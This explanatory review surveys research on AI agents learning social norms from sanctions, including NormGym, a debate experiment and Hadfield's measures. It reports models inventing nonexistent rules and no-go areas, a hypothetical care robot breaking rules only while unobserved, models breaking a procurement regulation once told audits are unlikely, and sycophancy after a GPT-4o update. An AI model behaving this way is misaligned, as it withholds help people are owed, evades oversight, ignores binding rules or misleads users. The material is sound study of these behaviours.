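Hadfield's group starts instead from what a perfect learner would achieve. It describes a community in three parts. A classification, C, labels each act in each situation as permissible or punishable. A sanctioning scheme, σ, gives the probability of each way members might respond to a violation. A joint policy, π\*, describes how everyone behaves, and it is an equilibrium if no member could do better by changing only their own behaviour. A newcomer doesn't know this combination, θ = (C, σ, π\*), so it holds beliefs about which combinations are possible and revises them as it gets feedback.

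The club is a very simple case because the newcomer considered only three possible classifications and took the sanctioning scheme, with its rates of 80% and 5%, as known. In a real community, it would also have to work out how strict people were, which is hard to separate from working out what the rules are. If a person in blue enters by the left door and nobody objects, there may be no rule about the door, or the members may be easygoing.

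The group then defines normative competence by comparing the newcomer with an agent that already knows θ. The newcomer's value is what it achieves for its own purposes, less what it loses through sanctions. Given a distribution μ over the communities it might enter, it is competent to within ε if

value with θ known − value achieved ≤ ε

Suppose the newcomer has watched the two entries and now arrives at the left door in a red coat, with no queue. It would lose 10 points if scolded, 1 for walking round to the right door, and 2 for taking off the coat. Its best choice is to take off the coat and use the right door, which loses it 3 points, plus an expected 0.5 from the 5% chance that the members scold it by mistake. An agent that knew the rule would take only the precaution that the rule required. It would lose about 2.2 points on average, with the three rules weighted by their current probabilities.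 The newcomer loses 3.5, so on this visit it is competent to within 1.3 points.

The definition measures how much worse the agent does because of its ignorance, not whether it has found the right rule. In the example, the newcomer could take off its coat and walk round to the right door every day without ever learning which precaution mattered. An agent can also be competent in this sense without complying with every norm, since a violation that nobody will punish does the agent no harm. Because μ covers a range of communities, an agent that had only memorised one community's norms would not qualify as competent.

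Hadfield's group expects high competence to be possible because human communities enforce norms in similar ways. An agent could learn in advance what sanctions generally look like and what sorts of rules groups tend to have, then enter a new community with a short list of candidate rules. That seems plausible, particularly for a language model trained on text about thousands of communities. But the definition sets a goal without giving a method for reaching it. Even a modest list of possible rules produces far too many combinations for an agent to consider each one, so its builders have to approximate.

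### Learning rules by watching who keeps them

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built an agent that makes one such approximation. In a simulated orchard beside a river, agents earned reward by eating apples, which grew back more slowly as the river got dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms. For example, agents could not take apples from someone else's territory, and cleaners had to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. A learner watched them and considered 68 candidate norms.

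The agents did not sanction one another. The learner assumed that the others all followed some shared set of rules and otherwise collected apples as efficiently as they could. For each candidate rule, it worked out how the agents would plan if that rule were in force, then checked how well this predicted what they did. Walking past ripe apples in a neighbour's territory makes little sense for an agent that wants apples, unless a rule forbids taking them. An earlier paper, *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), treats people's judgments in much the same way, with norms and desires as rival explanations of what somebody does. For example, an agent may pass the apples because of a rule or because it doesn't like apples.

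The 68 candidate rules can form about 300 billion billion possible sets, so Oldenburg and Tan had the learner judge each rule separately, as if it were the only one in force. This let the learner acquire most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier agents that learned norms from reward and punishment needed millions.

It also adopted many rules that did not exist. By the end it had adopted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it had adopted were real, or roughly four out of thirteen. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, 6% of the rules it adopted were real.

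Some of the false rules reflected facts about the world. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved around when it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner concluded that moving was forbidden then. Other false rules overlapped with real rules. In the club example, the three rules are competing explanations, so evidence for the ban on red also counts against the left-door rule. A learner that judges each rule separately doesn't lower its belief in one rule when another explains the evidence better, so it can end up believing several versions of the same norm.

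The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners around the orchard to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4, because it took these failures as a sign that there was no rule, when the rule was just hard to follow. A complaint from an unpaid cleaner would have shown that the rule existed, which is some reason to think that sanctions tell a learner more than it can get from watching alone. The experiment had no version with sanctions, so it can't show how much they add.

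Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether norms outlast the agents who hold them. Six agents lived for a fixed time, and a newcomer that knew no norms replaced each one when it died. A ban on eating too many apples survived three generations even when each life lasted only 50 steps, but the group forgot its obligations even when lives lasted 600 steps. Each obligation applied to one role, and with two agents in each role, a newcomer had only one other agent to learn it from. The agents also chose again every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through. These agents differ from the actors that Leibo and colleagues describe, and their designers made them want to comply. Still, the results suggest that both conjectures hold for norms that newcomers can see many others following, and may fail for obligations that few others carry out.

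### Learning to recognise disapproval

An agent can also learn, without explicit rules, to recognise the kind of scene that draws disapproval. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues gave each agent a classifier to do this. In one of their games, agents planted and ate berries of three colours. Berries of a given colour grew faster the more of the field that colour took up, so the group gained by settling on one. But half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Each agent took on the colour it had last planted, or turned grey if it had been eating without planting.

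Agents could zap one another with a beam. The first hit froze the target for a while, and a second soon afterwards took away 10 of its points. Whenever one agent was in range to zap another, a record available to all agents showed the scene just before and whether the agent zapped. A zap counted as disapproval, and holding back counted as approval. Each agent trained its own classifier on this record to predict which scenes would lead to a zap. It received a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted disapproval and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it did not.

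Nothing was forbidden in this experiment until the agents began to punish it, unlike in the taboo experiment by Köster and colleagues. Compared with groups without classifiers, groups with them were better at settling on one colour and earned more, even counting losses from punishment. They did not zap less, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped and when. Classifiers also raised earnings in a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

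However, some groups settled on blue berries, which nobody preferred. Early random zapping had happened to favour agents that planted blue, the classifiers learned this pattern, and the agents then enforced it. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. A method that learns what a group punishes will learn bad norms as readily as good ones, and if all the members use it, they can turn a chance pattern of punishment into a norm.

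Agents that could learn only from the sanctions they saw themselves did worse than agents with the full public record, but still better than agents without classifiers. A care robot is similarly limited, unless its owner connects it to other robots in the building. It also can't practise for hundreds of millions of steps, as these agents did.

Groups whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then declined, so the researchers stopped training the classifiers partway through. They are not certain why the decline happened, but they suggest that once everyone had stopped doing the punished thing, the classifiers received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as wrong, so the behaviour came back. Freezing a classifier prevents this, but a frozen classifier can't follow a norm that changes. An agent that stays in a community for years would need to remember old sanctions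 without treating them as permanent.

### Where the inference breaks down

The newcomer at the club had only three features of each entry to consider. A real entrant also has a tone of voice, and may have muddy shoes or an unpaid bill. Each extra feature makes it harder to match a sanction to the behaviour that caused it, which researchers call attribution, and a late reaction makes it harder still. Suppose residents avoid a care robot at lunch because of one of the twenty things it did that morning. Even if they always reacted to this offence and to nothing else, the robot would learn from each later lunch only whether it had repeated the offence that morning. It could need five more mornings to find the cause, even if it left out half of the remaining possible causes each time.

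The sanctions in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues contained no information that would shorten this search. When a newcomer broke the norm, established agents replied only "No response." The researchers tried several components for working out the norm. One analyzed only messages from established members. Another compared those messages with the newcomer's refused ones. A third kept a running estimate of what each member believed the norm to be. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs test whether the group would still have sanctioned a message without a particular feature.

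Silence is ambiguous as well. Vinitsky and colleagues treat an agent that does nothing as approving, while Wynn and colleagues treat a refusal to talk as the punishment. A resident who says nothing after a robot moves a chair may not mind, may not have noticed, or may have given up on correcting the robot. The calculation at the club works only because the newcomer knows how often members let a violation go unpunished.

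Li and colleagues removed this ambiguity from their tests. Every violation drew an immediate, public sanction, so a single unpunished act refuted any rule against it. Yet one leading model kept treating a false rule as a norm while other agents broke it 173 times without a penalty. Models evidently have trouble using the absence of sanctions as evidence, even when it is conclusive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real communities may give noisier feedback and have several norms at once, or norms that change.

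Sanctions are noisy partly because the same signal can have more than one use. Vinitsky and colleagues note that drivers honk to warn each other of danger as well as to complain, and their own agents sometimes zapped a rival to get at a berry. At the club, a scolding was 16 times as likely after a violation as after an innocent act (0.8 against 0.05). If members also scolded people after 30% of innocent acts, a scolding would be less than three times as likely after a violation, and a single one would be weak evidence.

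What an observer learns from a punishment also depends on the punisher's perceived motives. *What people learn from punishment* models observers who interpret a punishment using its severity and their beliefs about the authority's motives. An observer who thinks a guard is fair will learn something about the rules from a harsh penalty, while one who thinks the guard is spiteful may learn mostly about the guard. The paper suggests that some disagreements could last because an authority that believes it is acting justly and a punished person who believes the act was not very wrong each interpret the same punishment in light of their own beliefs. A newcomer who doesn't know who is fair could mistake a spiteful punishment for evidence of a norm, or dismiss a fair one as spite.

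Most places also contain more than one group. If the person in blue was a member of staff, and the club lets staff use any door, an agent can learn almost nothing about the colour red from the silence that followed. The comparison is informative only if the two people are alike in every other way that matters to the members. In a care home, residents, nurses and visiting families may have different standards for the same corridor. An agent that pooled all their reactions could infer an average standard that none of the groups accepts.

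Finally, some rules are hard to learn unless somebody breaks them. After the two entries at the club, it would be most useful to see someone in red use the right door. If that person were scolded, the probability of the rule about red would rise from 0.786 to 0.983. If nobody else tries it, the newcomer could put on its red coat and do so, with a 64% chance of being scolded. Using the point values given earlier, the newcomer would lose about 3.9 points more by experimenting than by playing safe, and would save about 0.6 points on each later visit, so it would take seven later visits to make up the loss. Hadfield's group makes the general point that if an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished, there is a limit to how small ε can get.

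An experiment of this kind may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a scolding, but clearly not when the possible rule concerns a patient's medicine or a locked door. An agent can get the same information without being punished by watching somebody else make the mistake, but only if somebody does. Hadfield's group therefore says an agent needs to be able to look for information, so that it can consult whoever decides what the group will punish. A newcomer in a red coat could also ask a member whether it may come in wearing it.

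## What tests of language-model agents have found

The most detailed test so far is NormGym, a set of simulated rooms laid out as grids, built by Li and colleagues. An agent can only wait or move one square at a time, so it can't ask anyone about the rules. It has to work out what the group forbids from how the others behave and whom the group punishes.

### A café with an unstated norm

The newcomer starts in a café with an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a door. At each step it receives a picture of the room and a list of everyone's positions. Five to nine other agents have errands of their own, and each wears an orange, green or blue shirt that marks its social group. Simple route-planning software controls them, and all but one follow the café's norm. The other takes the shortest route even if that breaks the norm, so the newcomer has some violations to learn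 from. When any agent breaks the norm, a red X appears beside it for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for each of its own violations, which is also the most it can earn from the whole errand.

Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary norms for these rooms. They tell the model that a norm may apply and ask it to work out what the norm is. At every step the model writes down its best guess. After 200 steps the guess is final, and the model keeps it for new test runs, half in the café and half in a room it hasn't seen, such as a library or a bank.

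In every test run the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent can't comply by luck. A run counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes its errand without any violations. Finishing is required because an agent could otherwise succeed by standing still. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they trained simple neural networks from scratch by reinforcement learning. One type of network finished all its errands in the café without penalties, but with them it waited on more than half of its steps and its score for completing errands fell to 10.7%.

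### How often models succeeded

The table gives the share of successful runs in the café for the three strongest models.

| Family of norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| Procedure (11) | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| Coordination (16) | The queue runs two squares to the left, then straight back from the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
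| Allocation (11) | Orange shirts sit top left, green bottom left, blue bottom right | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| All 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% of runs when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than from difficulty with the errands. The models also applied what they had learned fairly well in new rooms, where Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3% of runs. Opus 5 did worst on the allocation norms, most of which depend on the colour of an agent's shirt. These are the closest the test comes to norms that vary with who the actor is.

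Four small open models succeeded in at most 3.3% of runs, but they completed fewer than half of their errands, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they can learn norms.

The human score of 88.0% reflects the best performance on each norm, not the average, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. Fifty people each tried two norms from a selection of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If each person simply succeeded or failed, with a 41% chance of success, at least one of four people would succeed about 88% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a typical person doing worse than Opus 5.

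### Learning mostly from their own mistakes

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, but the models kept breaking the norm and losing points. Guesses improved most after the model's own violations, less after somebody else's, and hardly at all after unpunished behaviour. Most participants in the human test, by contrast, said they learned by watching others, or by both watching others and making their own mistakes.

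The 173 counterexamples mentioned earlier come from a run with GPT-5.6 Sol. From step 40 to step 96, the model's guess was that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. The other agents made about three such moves per step, and no red X appeared. The model changed its guess only when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

This seriously weakens the argument that agents should learn from sanctions, since Leibo and colleagues value sanctions largely for what they teach onlookers. If agents learn only from sanctions against themselves, each new care robot will have to repeat the previous robot's mistakes with residents to learn the same norms.

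But the design of the experiment may explain part of the weakness. The model's context window includes a written record of its last ten steps, along with up to five earlier steps on which it broke the norm. This record gives everyone's positions but only the model's own sanctions. Another agent's sanction appears only as a red X in that step's picture, which the model doesn't see again. Unless the model mentions the X in its reasoning, it has no record of it afterwards. A fairer comparison would include everyone's sanctions in the written record. The missing sanctions can't fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's weakness, though, because it saw new counterexamples at almost every step.

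The final guesses also contained many rules that didn't exist. Li and colleagues split each guess into separate rules and found that 43% of the rules from Opus 5 were neither part of the norm nor implied by it. In one run, Opus 5 correctly worked out that the queue bent to the left and that agents should join at the back, but it also added a compulsory route to the exit and several areas to keep out of.

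Opus 5 was nonetheless the most successful model, probably because unnecessary caution often adds only a few steps to an errand. The test penalises violations heavily and needless precautions very little. In a care home, a robot that invented its own no-go areas could be more of a problem, for example by refusing to enter a room where a resident needed help.

### Training the ability directly

Li and colleagues also tried to teach a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn norms. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising the norms it was trained on. In one exercise, the model read the history of a run and picked the norm from a list. In others, it chose a permissible move for itself or judged whether another agent's move would break the norm.

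The model got much better at the exercises. For example, its accuracy at picking the norm rose from 16.6% to 47.0% on norms it had not trained on. In the full test, its success rate rose only from 0 to 13.7% (7 of 51 runs), and it needed a mixture of choosing moves and judging other agents' moves to reach that rate.

Some of this gain could reflect better navigation, since the model's score for completing errands nearly doubled. But training only on choosing moves raised that score by almost as much and led to just one successful run, so training on judging others' moves probably helped too. The trained model still hardly changed its guesses after watching other agents. A larger model might benefit more, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only a small one.

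### A debate that shuts out violators

In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, established agents sanction a newcomer by refusing to talk to it. The newcomer, built on Google's small Gemma-3 4B model, discusses difficult multiple-choice questions with two established agents built on OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano model. If the newcomer's latest message follows the group's norm, the others share their reasoning, which tends to improve the newcomer's answers. Otherwise they share nothing. The newcomer only watches at first, but takes part more and more over 50 questions.

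The 48 norms concern the wording or layout of messages. One requires a lightning-bolt emoji, another the word "true" exactly twice, and a third the made-up word "drendal" in place of "and".

Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a memory of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the norm, even when they used a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, and it answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. They conclude that models need a separate component for working out norms. However, they never mentioned a norm in the newcomer's instructions, and told it only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others wouldn't engage. Most of the components they then added came with instructions to look for a norm, so the improvement could come partly from knowing that there was a norm to find, which an operator could tell an agent in one sentence.

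Each component rewrites the newcomer's message before the other agents see it. The simplest, Direct Edit, shows a model some past conversations and asks it to make the new message consistent with them, without stating a rule. The other three, described earlier, put the norm into words and then edit the message to fit. Infer + Edit uses only established agents' messages, Contrastive also uses refused messages, and Theory of Mind uses each agent's beliefs.

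Direct Edit did best, following the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit did about as well with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models that Wynn and colleagues used for the components. But its rate was only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, presumably because one wrong description spoils every message the model edits to fit it. More elaborate reasoning didn't help much. When the Theory of Mind component also considered what the others thought of the newcomer, its average on six norms rose from 20.0% to 21.1%.

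Some failures may have had little to do with learning. Components inserted a required symbol or phrase 61% of the time, but used a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time. A model could know that it needed "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Other failures are harder to explain. Direct Edit running on Qwen3 8B complied 62% of the time when the norm was to begin with the made-up word "gramblix", but less than 2% of the time when the word was "zorbax". These norms differ only in the word, so success with one norm is weak evidence that a model could learn another.

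### Copying habits along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual established agents habits that the group did not enforce. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the habits were to include a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The Theory of Mind component identified the lightning bolt but classified the three habits as compulsory too. It also invented uses for them, such as a star for secondary points in a list.

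Combinations of component and model that followed the norm better also tended to copy more habits, and many combinations copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Components that took refusals into account still over-imitated, though somewhat less.

Wynn and colleagues tested whether models would copy less if copying had a drawback. They limited messages to 200 words and replaced the habits with long-winded ones, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. They told both the newcomer and its component about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for almost every combination, and both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. The fall was steepest for the combinations that had copied most before, so Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying.

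They contrast this with the preschoolers, who copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying meant a loss. But a newcomer that thinks the sonnet is compulsory has good reason to write one, even if the sonnet uses up most of the available words. The models may have responded sensibly to losing those words but been wrong about the norm. Direct Edit is a particularly poor test of selectivity because it tells models to match the patterns in the transcripts, including habits.

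### Why the two tests disagree

Li and colleagues found much less confusion when they ran a similar check. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move or always leaving by the same door. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, which forbade using a particular door. In one case, it took the pauses as a sign that agents were queueing and giving way, and it missed the rule about the door. But it never mistook the habit for the norm.

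This may be because GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than any model Wynn and colleagues used in their components. In the debates, however, the strongest model was no more selective. Gemma 4 31B followed norms best, and copying tended to increase with norm-following.

The sanctions were also easier to interpret in the grid world. A red X marks one agent's move on one step, so only a few things could have prompted it, whereas a refusal to talk is a response to a whole message, and any word, symbol or feature of the layout could have caused it.

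The habits differed too. The grid world's habit of pausing after every move has little in common with a rule about where to sit, whereas Wynn and colleagues drew most of their habits from the same list as their norms, so a star and a lightning bolt look equally likely to be compulsory. The debates did make the problem easier in one respect. If only one of the two established agents uses a star and they still talk to each other, the star can't be compulsory. In the grid world, all the others shared the habit, so the newcomer could rule it out only by noticing that the others didn't object when it failed to pause.

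Finally, the two tests count different things. Wynn and colleagues count every habit that the newcomer copies, whereas an agent in the grid world could copy the pauses and still score a success if it kept to the norm. The invented rules in Opus 5's guesses suggest that even leading models mix unnecessary behaviour with the norm when little discourages it. The check on GPT-5.6 Sol used eight norms that the model had already mastered, so it shows how the model handles distraction when performing at its best.

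The experiments suggest that smaller models often fail to tell a norm from a habit when the sanction is vague and the habit resembles the norm, but they don't support a general claim that language models can't tell the two apart. Separating the effects of model size, vague sanctions and similar habits would require running the same models in both settings with the same kinds of habit.

### Newer models and other experiments

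Neither test included the newest models. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Eight agents in two groups with meaningless names divided points among themselves for ten rounds. Each agent then had ten points to divide between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep some for itself.

In some versions Chen replaced the ten rounds with a scripted history. If the history showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism nearly disappeared. If it showed the agent's own group favouring the other side, the agent did too. This happened with all 15 of the OpenAI models. The agents were therefore following what they had seen others do, although nobody had punished anyone for doing otherwise. Such agents would probably join the queue at the silent bus stop, but they might also pick up the other passengers'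 habits.

GPT-6 Astra's fairness also depended on the history it was given. It split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when the history came from real rounds, but it responded strongly to a scripted history in which the groups were hostile to each other.

Another of Chen's results makes it more plausible that the way Li and colleagues presented sanctions affected what models learned. When an agent was betrayed by members of its own group, a public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired the damage better than an apology or compensation did. Agents can evidently respond to a sanction against someone else when they read about it in plain words, although responding to a reprimand is easier than working out an unknown norm.

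Chen also found that the wording of instructions can matter a great deal with weaker models. Rewriting them in plain prose reduced the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.77 points to about zero, while the effect persisted under every rewording on the nine stronger models. This is a reason to be cautious about the debate experiment, much of which used small models and a single set of prompts.

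An experiment on some smaller and older models suggests that exclusion teaches agents little by itself. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had groups of four agents pay into a common fund for 20 rounds. Agents rated one another, and those with poor ratings had fewer chances to join groups later. Agents that paid less than their partners got worse ratings, but this led to little correction in what they paid the next round. Exclusion mainly changed who played with whom. Discussion before each round made the correction more than five times as large, although it didn't raise average payments.

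In each round, Muralidharan and colleagues also privately asked agents what others typically paid and what amount was acceptable, because agents can behave alike through imitation or self-interest without sharing a norm. Asking these questions raised average payments with all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 points out of 10. Li and colleagues ask a model to write down its guess about the norm at every step, so they may also be changing the behaviour they measure. An agent without that prompt might learn less.

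*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* tests whether agents sanction others as people do. In one of its simulations, a GPT-4o agent watched a player with $10 refuse to share any of it. The agent could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Among agents given varied personalities, 64.8% punished the selfish player when others would find out, and 48.9% did so in private. The researchers attribute the difference to concern for reputation, and the punishment in private to a genuine preference for fairness.

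The researchers had no results from people in the private condition to compare with this, and GPT-4o may just have been completing a familiar story about selfishness and punishment. The human experiments they tuned the agents to reproduce were published in 2014 and 2016, so they could have been in the model's training data. Even if they weren't, every language model's training data includes discussions of fairness. The simulation shows that agents can act out a familiar norm, but it gives little evidence about whether they could learn an unfamiliar one.

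### Conditions the tests leave out

The norm never changes in either the grid world or the debates, so an agent could do very well by learning it once and ignoring all later evidence, like the frozen classifiers described earlier. The levelling-off after 50 steps suggests ignoring later evidence could be a problem for current models, but neither test measures this.

Sanctions are also perfectly reliable, unlike those in the Dutch survey. Models would probably score lower in a community as inconsistent as most real ones, because a newcomer there has to rely more on what people let pass, and models used that kind of evidence least.

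On the other hand, a model's main advantage is what it already knows about common norms, and it can't use that knowledge when the norms in a test are arbitrary. A care robot could start with reasonable guesses about queues, noise and personal space, and would need to learn only how its own building differed. The tests may therefore underestimate how well an agent would manage overall.

The other members follow a script, so they never explain a rule, make an exception for a beginner or lose patience. Unscripted agents do some of these things. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posts containing commands to create digital tokens spread into communities devoted to other subjects. *MoltNet* (2026) found at least one complaint in 21 of the 30 affected communities that discussed the posts. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that potentially risky instructions were more likely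 than others to draw objections.

These objections were in words, so they gave an offender more to learn from than a red X or silence would. But agents may not need local knowledge to object to spam and dangerous advice, since they could have learned to do so in general training. Among the communities that discussed the token posts but received none, half also complained about them. Neither study establishes whether the agents changed their behaviour after others objected to it.

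## Avoiding sanctions and accepting a norm

Because NormGym penalises every violation, an agent that only aims to keep its points has as much reason to comply as one committed to the norm. The difference matters when nobody is watching. For example, a care robot might learn that residents object when it moves their belongings, then move them only while the residents are at lunch.

### Two ways to regard a rule

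The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described these two attitudes in *The Concept of Law* (1961). From what he called the external point of view, a rule is a fact about other people that helps to predict when they will react with hostility. From the internal point of view, it is a standard for one's own conduct and a reason to criticise anyone who breaks it. For example, an outside observer might notice only that cars tend to stop when a traffic light turns red, but the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop.

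People can take the internal point of view without thinking a rule is good. Hart allowed that they may accept rules out of habit or because they want to do as others do, so their acceptance of a norm doesn't settle whether it deserves acceptance.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) applies the distinction to AI agents and gives reasons to doubt that sanctions alone would control them. Very capable agents might become impossible to switch off, and their motives might differ so much from ours that threats wouldn't deter them. An agent that took the internal point of view would comply even without sanctions.

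In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and colleagues draw a similar idea from the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. Smith thought that a moral person imagines how an "impartial spectator", a fair-minded and well-informed observer, would judge their conduct, and tries to avoid deserving blame even when nobody would blame them. Martha, who left Kim's diaries unread, behaved as Smith's moral person would.

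Hadfield and colleagues want AI agents to have a digital version of this spectator. But they first describe it as predicting how a community would classify an act and how likely punishment is, then adjusting to the risk. An agent that did only this would read the diaries if it were sure it wouldn't be caught. They therefore add a separate requirement, normative compliance, which means following a group's norms even when a violation would go unpunished.

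### Counting the violations nobody sees

Their measure of compliance, sanction regret, is the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond what it would commit if it behaved as the group's established members do. In symbols, let C be 1 for a punishable act and 0 for any other, π the agent's way of behaving, and π\* the group's:

SR(π) = E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) | π] − E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) | π\*]

Here E is an expected value, sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the act at time t, and γ is a discount factor that can make later violations count for less. The formula doesn't depend on whether anyone sees or punishes the act.

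Suppose two agents each have 100 chances to gain a point by breaking a rule. Group members watch on ten of these occasions and punish every violation they see. The first agent never breaks the rule. The second can tell when members are watching and breaks it the 90 times they aren't. If established members never break the rule and there is no discounting, the results are as follows.

| | Agent that always keeps the rule | Agent that avoids sanctions |
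|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 0 | 90 |
| Sanctions received | 0 | 0 |
| Sanction regret | 0 | 90 |

Normative competence takes off points only for sanctions, so it ranks the second agent higher. An owner who saw only the points and the complaints would also prefer the second agent.

The comparison with π\* means that an agent need not be stricter than its neighbours. If established members broke the rule on five of the 100 occasions, the two agents' regrets would be −5 and 85. But the measure doesn't account for an agent's reasons, so an agent that complied only because it wrongly believed someone was always watching would also score zero. The measure is also very hard to calculate outside a simulation, because it includes violations that nobody saw.

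Researchers can test whether an agent accepts a norm or only avoids sanctions in a simulated room, where they know the norm and can record every move. They could remove the penalty for some violations, tell the agent which ones, and see whether it still complied. Neither NormGym nor the debates that Wynn and colleagues designed included such a test.

### When a sanction becomes a price

A penalty can also change how people regard a rule. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The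 centres dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) reported the same pattern in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*. Late arrivals increased most among families that had already been late more often.

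One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. In Hart's terms, they moved from the internal point of view to the external one. The other explanation is that parents had feared something worse, such as the centre expelling their child, and they learned from the fine that the worst was only 10 shekels. In that case, they had been weighing the consequences all along. Gneezy and Rustichini couldn't rule out either explanation, so the study doesn't prove that a penalty can destroy people's acceptance of a norm.

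The effect may also not be general. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and survey respondents asked about hypothetical fines of this kind say they would be late less often. A frown is also not much like a fine. A fine sets a price for the offence, and paying it settles the matter, but someone who gets a frown may not know what will happen next time.

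Some language models respond to a fine much as the parents did. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a toner cartridge supplier for a company. The researchers instructed the models to be careful about costs, but also told them that a regulation required large purchases to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. In some trials, the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, so a model that only weighed costs would break the rule.

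Adding this information reduced compliance in seven of the 12 models. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% with Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% with Gemma 4 31B, but by only 4 percentage points with Llama 4 Maverick. The other five models complied every time with or without it. As in the day-care study, the explanation is uncertain, because the fine and the weak enforcement were introduced together. Across all the experiments, the models' stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so the violations generally didn't result from overlooking the rule.

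### Seeking approval

An agent can also give too much weight to what people think of it. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made this tendency much worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

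The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals in training. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead partly because users who tried it liked it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found further evidence that users' approval is a poor guide to accuracy. They tested how often GPT-5.4-mini gave correct answers while a simulated user kept arguing for wrong ones. It was correct 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree as much as possible. In separate studies, about 400 people used the same assistants to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. These participants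 rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the most agreeable version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

Models can become sycophantic before they are trained on ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at successive stages of training. Before the models were trained on people's preferences between answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had apparently learned much of their agreeableness from pretraining and from examples of good answers. Removing ratings from training would therefore not be enough to make an agent independent of its user's approval.

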